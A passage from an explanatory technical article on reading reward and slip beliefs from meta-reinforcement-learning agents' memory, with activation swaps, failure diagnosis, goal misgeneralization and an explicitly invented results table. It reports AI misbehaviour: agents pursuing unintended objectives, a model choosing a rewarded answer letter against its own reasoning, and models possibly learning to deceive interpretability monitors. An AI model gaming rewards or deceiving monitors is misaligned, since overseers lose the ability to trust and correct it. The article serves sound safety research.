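|---|---|---|---|---|
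| Left, right, left, right | Every move succeeds | Middle | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Left, left, right, right | The first and third moves slip | Middle | 0.88 | 0.5 |

Both histories have the same number of moves in each direction, the same last action and no rewards. The slip probe's output should differ between them by 3.58 in log-odds, and the goal probe's should not differ.

To test the goal belief, the tester sends the agent to A in two runs with the same moves and slips. The agent finds a reward in the first run, but in the second it finds nothing and accepts the payment. At the start of the next episode, when the agent is back in the middle, the correct goal belief for A is 0.8 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. The slip belief should be the same in both.

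In a simpler version of this test, Perez and colleagues moved a cart-pole agent's target, and the agent passed because only its estimate of the target changed. If the wrong readout changes in the corridor, the tester should first check that the training tasks were crossed, since the change would be correct if reward and dynamics were correlated across those tasks.

### Step 5: Swap one belief and watch what the agent does

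The first four steps show what a probe can read from memory. To find out whether the policy uses it, the tester takes the part of memory that carries the reward belief in one run, the donor, and puts it into another run, the receiver. If the belief lies along a single direction v of length 1, the edited memory is

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v.

The tester leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. If a belief spans several dimensions, the tester makes the same replacement in each.

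In the corridor, the agent's behavior in two situations reveals both beliefs. At the start of a new episode, its first move shows which end it prefers. The second situation arises when the agent has reached A, found it empty and received the offer with five steps left. If the agent is nearly certain of the goal and slip rate, the value of walking on is roughly as follows.

| Belief in memory | First move from the middle | Value of walking from A to B | Response to the 0.5 offer |
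|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.1 | Left | 0.18 | Accept |
| Goal at A, slip rate 0.4 | Left | 0.07 | Accept |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.1 | Right | 0.73 | Walk on |
| Goal at B, slip rate 0.4 | Right | 0.27 | Accept |

In one test, the receiver has the beliefs in the first row and the donor has those in the last. Swapping only the reward belief should make the receiver go right from the middle and walk on from A. Neither run would do both by itself. If the receiver goes right but accepts the offer, the swap has probably also changed its slip belief. In the converse test, the receiver believes the goal is at B and the slip rate is low, while the donor believes the goal is at A and the slip rate is high. Swapping only the dynamics belief should make the receiver accept the offer but still go right from the middle.

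The donor and receiver should match in position, step number, last action and last reward, so that the swap changes little else. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses 100 closely matched pairs of game boards in this way. The boards in each pair differ only in the location of one opposing piece but have different best moves.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested such swaps in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40 percent of cases if the cheese was somewhere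 else in the second maze, and in 11 percent if it was in the same place.

The 11 percent matters because it measures the disturbance from swapping activity that should mean the same thing. The corridor test should therefore include donors with the same goal belief as the receiver. The 40 percent shows that a goal representation can influence behavior without controlling it. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

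The cheese was visible in every image, so the maze network did not infer its goal from rewards. It also sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in agents trained to reach one colored shape and then another. The agents' preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. A corridor agent that trained first with the goal always at A might keep a tendency to go left that no swap of beliefs removes. The tester should therefore swap beliefs in both directions and compare the results.

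The test also needs random edits as a control. Bush and colleagues tried to make their Sokoban agent take a longer route by adding the probes' vectors to its memory. In levels with two possible paths for the agent, this worked 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer, while random vectors of similar length worked about 30 percent of the time. For edits meant to change a box's route, the rates were 56 to 81 percent with the probes' vectors and 4 to 32 percent with random ones.

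Bush and colleagues repeated part of each edit at every step. In the corridor, a single edit should be enough, because the evidence from earlier episodes remains only in the agent's memory. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) similarly requires a single edit to a recurrent model to produce the intended later trajectory, not just an immediate change in output. If the corridor agent returns to its old destination after a few steps, its network may have restored the old belief from another copy.

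The tester can also mix the original and replacement beliefs instead of swapping them completely. When Ehrlich and colleagues did this, their transformer made intermediate predictions. If the tester gradually moves a corridor agent's slip belief from low to high, the agent should likewise become more willing to accept the offer, probably with a sharp change near the break-even point.

The tester can also use swaps to decide which probe direction to trust, by fitting ridge probes with a range of constants, choosing the probe whose swaps work best on some tasks, and reporting its results on others. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same subspace for reading and swapping, so the two results can be compared directly. If the goal and slip directions overlap, the tester can remove from the goal edit whatever would change the slip probe's output. The slip probe then cannot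 detect a side effect of the edit, so the tester has to rely on the offer to check for one.

### An invented set of results

The table below gives invented figures for three corridor agents with different network designs. In the first five rows, cells with two numbers show the goal probe's score first and the slip probe's second.

| Invented result | Separated | Mixed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
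| R² on the trained network | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| R² on an untrained network | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| R² from position and last action | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.26, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.06 |
| R² with shuffled beliefs | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.05 |
| R² in the other condition | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.41, −0.15 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Change in slip readout after slips (correct: 3.58) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
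| Change in goal readout after slips (correct: 0) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward swap changes the destination | 93% | 84% | 6% |
| Reward swap makes the agent walk past the offer | 90% | 47% | 5% |
| Dynamics swap makes the agent accept the offer | 91% | 66% | 7% |
| Dynamics swap changes the destination | 3% | 27% | 4% |

The separated and mixed agents look alike in the first four rows. The mixed agent's slip probe then fails when the goal belief changes, and its goal readout changes in response to slips. Swapping its reward belief usually redirects it, but about half the time it then accepts an offer that its original slip belief should lead it to refuse.

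The misleading agent has the best probe scores, but an untrained network does nearly as well, which suggests that this design preserves most of the history regardless of its weights. A linear probe can add up the evidence in that preserved history, so the agent also passes Steps 3 and 4. Only the swaps show that its policy does not depend on what the probes found.

### What can go wrong

A failed swap in the misleading agent has more than one possible explanation. If the agent earns close to the optimal return, its policy must be using the evidence, and the probes have probably found a copy that the policy doesn't use. The tester could try another layer, or search for a direction by optimizing the effect of swaps directly. If the return is poor, the policy may not use the information at all. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, basic properties of the game were perfectly readable before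 reinforcement learning began. Whose turn it was remained readable after training, but changing the activity along that direction did not by itself determine the move.

A policy may also store the values of its actions instead of its beliefs. One agent may be certain that the slip rate is low but think the goal is equally likely to be at either end, while another is certain that the goal is at B but unsure of the slip rate. As with PEARL's critic, the walk from A to B can have the same value for both agents, and a memory that held only this value would be the same in both cases. But over a varied set of histories, the value would correlate with beliefs about both the goal and the slip rate, so each probe could score fairly well.

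The tester can look for this by comparing histories that have equal action values but different beliefs. The probes should give different results for these histories, and swapping beliefs between them should leave the current choice unchanged but affect later ones. In this example, the agent with the second set of beliefs should go right in the next episode, while the other has no reason to prefer either end. Balcells and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because the beliefs in their language models also determined the next-symbol prediction. They changed the beliefs in a direction that did not change that prediction, and still found a distinctive effect on the models' internal activity.

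The places an agent visits can reveal both parameters. After a few episodes, an agent that favors B spends most of its time on the right, and one that expects to slip is more likely to stop when it finds an end empty. A probe could recover the goal belief from the agent's position and the slip belief from how its earlier episodes ended. The position control accounts for only part of this, since memory also records past positions. Forced histories are a better check because the tester can send agents with different beliefs through the same cells for the same number of steps.

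Finally, the agent may have no belief about slip at all, as could happen in the plain corridor without the offer. An agent can behave perfectly there and still have a low slip score, so the score doesn't show whether the two beliefs are mixed. The tester should therefore first confirm that both parameters affect the best action.

If the parameter matters and the probe still fails, the tester can train the same network with supervision to report the correct belief. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used this comparison for recurrent agents that had to steer a hidden finite-state machine into a rewarded state. With supervision, the network tracked the machine's state perfectly, even over sequences four times as long as those in training. Agents trained on reward failed the state probe on 86 of 103 machines in which no input led two different states to the same next state.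 The history determined the state in these machines, so the agents had no uncertainty to represent, but the comparison also works for beliefs. If the supervised network learns the slip belief and the reward-trained one does not, the problem is the training, not the size or design of the memory.

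## Diagnosing a failure: wrong reward belief, wrong dynamics belief or wrong policy

If an agent walks to the wrong end of a corridor and earns nothing, working readouts of goal and slip can help explain why.

This corridor is longer than the earlier one. End A is six cells from the agent, and end B is three cells in the other direction. The agent has nine moves left and can't turn back once it sets off. Reaching the true goal gives a reward of 1. The agent's experience so far supports a belief of 0.6 that the goal is at A. The agent needs at least six of its nine moves to succeed to reach A, but only three to reach B.

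| Slip rate the agent believes in | Chance of reaching A | Value of choosing A | Chance of reaching B | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.4 × 0.97 = 0.39 |

The agent should go to A if it believes the slip rate is 0.1 and to B if it believes the rate is 0.4. Its belief about the goal is the same in both rows. If it walks to B, it may still think the goal is more likely to be at A but that A is too far away, though an observer would naturally assume it expected the goal at B.

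### From readouts to causes

As when fitting the probes, the tester should compare each readout with the correct posterior, not with the true goal and slip rate. For example, if the agent's only attempted move slipped, the correct posterior probability of the higher slip rate is 0.8, even if the true rate is 0.1. Given that posterior, B is worth 0.39 and A is worth 0.35, so an agent that chooses B has chosen correctly even if the goal turns out to be at A.

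The tester then works out which end is best given the two readouts. If the agent chose the other end, the policy is probably at fault. If the agent's choice fits its readouts, the tester replaces one readout at a time with the correct belief and checks whether the best end changes. In the table, "correct" means a readout agrees with the correct posterior.

| Cause | Goal readout | Slip readout | Does the choice fit the readouts? | Test that decides |
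|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Correct | Correct | Yes | Repeat the task many times. The average return is close to the best possible. |
| Wrong reward belief | Wrong | Correct | Yes | Put the correct goal belief into memory. The agent changes its destination. |
| Wrong dynamics belief | Correct | Wrong | Yes | Put the correct slip belief into memory. The agent changes its destination. |
| Poor planning | Correct | Correct | No | Vary the distances and the time left. No single goal explains the agent's choices. |
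| Different objective | Correct | Correct | No | Move the suspected objective away from the goal. The agent competently follows it. |
| Policy doesn't use the beliefs that the probes found | Correct | Correct | No | Swap either belief. The agent's behavior stays the same. |
| Task unlike any in training | Often confident | Often confident | Either | Compare the agent's predictions with what happens next. |

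Some failures occur only when both beliefs are wrong. Suppose the agent should believe that the goal is in A with probability 0.7 and that the slip rate is almost certainly low, but the readouts give a probability of 0.6 for A and a slip rate that is almost certainly high. The agent goes to B. Correcting either belief alone would send it to A. If only the goal belief were corrected, A would be worth 0.34 and B 0.29.

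The tester can also measure how much of a loss comes from the policy. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* compares an agent's action with the best action in each possible state, averages the shortfall over the agent's decoded belief, and splits the result into two parts. The belief-action gap is what the agent lost by not taking the best action for its belief. The rest is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting. Suppose the corridor agent's readouts give a 0.6 probability that the goal is in A and a slip rate of 0.1, but the agent goes to B. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn almost 1, while going to A without knowing earns 0.60 and going to B earns 0.40. Of the total shortfall of about 0.60, uncertainty accounts for 0.40 and the policy for 0.20.

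The paper applied this measure to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a maze with a key and a locked door. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. A probe's accuracy at identifying the model's exact position also fell after reasoning, from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. The model's actions therefore fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs were less precise. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

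These figures depend on how much the model valued each state, which the researchers inferred from its actions. Their value model predicted only 45.2 percent of new actions after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. Inferring values from behavior also can't reveal that an agent is consistently pursuing the wrong thing, because its actions will fit the inferred values. In the corridor, the tester knows the true reward and can compute the gap with both the inferred values and the true reward. A gap that is small with the inferred values but large with the true reward would suggest that the agent has a different objective.

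### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained on. The best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

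Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a policy with no goal. In a small gridworld, this test gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition sets no formal threshold for "low reward". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

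Both definitions rely on behavior, which can mislead in a single task. The corridor agent that overestimates the slip rate walks efficiently to B and earns nothing, so it appears to be pursuing a goal at B. If the floor is new to it, a behavioral test could count this as goal misgeneralization, even though the agent is pursuing the intended reward with a wrong belief about the dynamics. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics and goals to understanding the reward, but in this case a mistake about the dynamics looks like a mistake about the goal.

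Correct rewards don't prevent the problem, because two objectives can have the same optimal policies throughout training but lead to very different results elsewhere. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a training method may then produce an agent with the unintended objective if the method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others.

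A few tasks that separate the objectives may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games, including one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. With randomly drawn levels, the agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third game, about 1 percent was enough. If ignoring the true goal lowers the return by at most 1, and only in 1 percent of levels, the average return falls by at most 0.01, so training does little to correct the error.

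Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is largest, meaning its return is furthest below the best possible. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization under any change in how often the available levels occur. The practical versions usually did better than training on random levels, and in the cheese game all of them worked when 1 percent of the levels were separating levels. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than random training because it estimated regret badly. A designer of meta-reinforcement learning tasks also has to choose the right baseline for measuring regret. Compared with an agent that knows the goal, even a perfect agent in the corridor has a regret of 0.40, because it has to choose an end before it can find out where the goal is.

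An agent can pursue an unintended objective consistently. Brown and Young gave their maze agents pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, and scored each object by how often an agent chose it. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 percent of held-out pairs. A tester could therefore infer an agent's objective by offering it many such choices, which is more informative than watching one failure.

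### A correct belief can serve the wrong objective

A meta-reinforcement learning agent has a belief about which task it is in and an objective that its policy pursues given that belief. The CoinRun agents had no memory, so they could not form a belief about the task from experience, and their failure was entirely in what they had learned to pursue. An agent with memory can fail because its belief about the task is wrong or because it learned to pursue the wrong objective.

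For example, suppose that in training, an episode could end early only when the agent reached the goal. The policy might have learned to end episodes as quickly as possible instead of learning to collect rewards. It would still need an accurate goal belief to do this. If that agent is then placed in a corridor where a door one cell away ends the episode and gives no reward, it leaves by the door, even though its goal readout correctly gives a probability of 0.95 for A and its slip readout is also correct. The failure comes from the policy, which never learned to pursue the reward that the readout correctly identified.

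An experiment described by Shah and colleagues shows how hard it can be to distinguish a wrong reward belief from a wrong policy by behavior alone. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from task to task, and it received its past rewards as an input. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. It may have still believed that the partner's order was correct, or it may have learned to follow partners whatever it believed about the order. A readout of its belief about the order would help distinguish these explanations.

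Even the agent's own estimate of future reward may not reveal its objective. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, which makes this estimate, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

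A language model's reasoning can also disagree with its actions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model's reasoning could then support a different, correct option while it still chose A, the letter that training had rewarded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that known cases of goal misgeneralization are too mild to support predictions of catastrophe and often involve very simple systems. It notes that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, as one of Langosco and colleagues' agents did. Such an explanation is good evidence that the model understands the goal, but weaker evidence of how it will act.

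A tester can check the agent's objective directly by adding something that gives no reward but that the agent may have learned to value. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b by placing a key in a maze that had no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Probes for only the model's position and the goal's location would not have revealed this bias toward the key.

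### Outside the training tasks

Even an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can only choose among the possibilities its training covered. Suppose the corridor agent has trained on slip rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and the real rate is 0.8. After eight slips in ten attempts, Bayes' rule gives the 0.4 rate a probability of more than 0.9999. The readout looks certain because 0.4 explains the slips far better than 0.1 does. The agent would put its chance of reaching B within nine moves at 0.97, but the real chance is 0.26.

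A learned belief update may not even follow Bayes' rule in such a case. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that outside VariBAD's training distribution, the inference will be wrong and the policy will not be able to interpret the changed belief. They suggest that the decoder's prediction errors could serve as a warning sign. In the corridor, a slip rate of 0.4 would produce eight or more slips in ten attempts only about 1 percent of the time, so a monitor tracking prediction errors could raise an alarm while the slip readout still looked certain.

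This check works for the dynamics because every attempted move tests the agent's predictions. It fails for the reward if the agent no longer receives a reward signal after deployment, as may happen when the reward came from a simulator. The agent must then infer the goal from cues. Suppose a lamp marked the correct end in 90 percent of training tasks but does so only half the time in deployment. After seeing the lamp at A, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to A being the correct end, and no later experience corrects that belief. The reward decoder may be badly wrong, but its error can't be measured without rewards.

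Engineers also have to decide what the network receives in place of the missing reward. If they fill in zeros, an agent like RL² will treat each zero as evidence about the goal. It could reach the true goal at A, receive a zero and infer that the goal is at B. A safer design withholds rewards in some training tasks and gives the network a separate input that indicates when the reward is missing.

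*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there. It went back for the coin where a standard agent got stuck. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which of them is rewarded. The preference for the coin has to come from earlier training or from assumptions built into the method. The same paper also shows why success rates are a poor guide to objectives. The standard agent collected the coin in 59 percent of the new levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5 percent, so the standard agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The paper suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding hazards.

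### Should anyone rely on these readouts for safety?

The main argument for readouts is that behavior alone can't separate agents that act alike in training. Friedl and colleagues prove their result for training methods that treat such agents as interchangeable, but a developer who also examines the agents' beliefs can tell some of them apart. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest using interpretability to select models that behave well for good reasons. Readouts can also give an early warning. If the corridor agent's beliefs favor A but its first step is toward B, a monitor can stop it before it arrives. Readouts also help developers choose a repair, since more practice on slippery floors could fix a wrong dynamics belief but would do little for a policy that heads for the nearest exit.

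A readout can be ambiguous in the same way as a goal. In a corridor whose ends are equally far away, the agent always walks to the end it thinks is more likely to hold the goal, so a probe fitted there might have learned to predict the agent's destination instead of its goal belief. In the longer corridor, an agent that gives A a probability of 0.6 but expects a slippery floor correctly heads for B. A probe that had learned the destination would indicate a goal at B, and the tester would diagnose a wrong reward belief even though the belief was right. To avoid this, the tester should fit and check the probe on histories in which the more likely end and the better destination differ.

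Using readouts in training is riskier than using them only for monitoring. Shah and colleagues caution that selecting models with interpretability tools may produce a model that also deceives those tools. A developer who penalizes an agent whenever its goal readout looks wrong might change the readout without changing the goal the agent acts on. It is safer to reserve at least one readout for checking and never use it in training.

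Readouts are therefore more useful for detecting problems than for showing that an agent is safe. A clear mismatch between beliefs and actions is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate. If they match, the developer still has to test the agent on tasks where pursuing the intended reward would lead to different behavior from pursuing other goals it may have learned, and check its predictions wherever the real task might differ from training.
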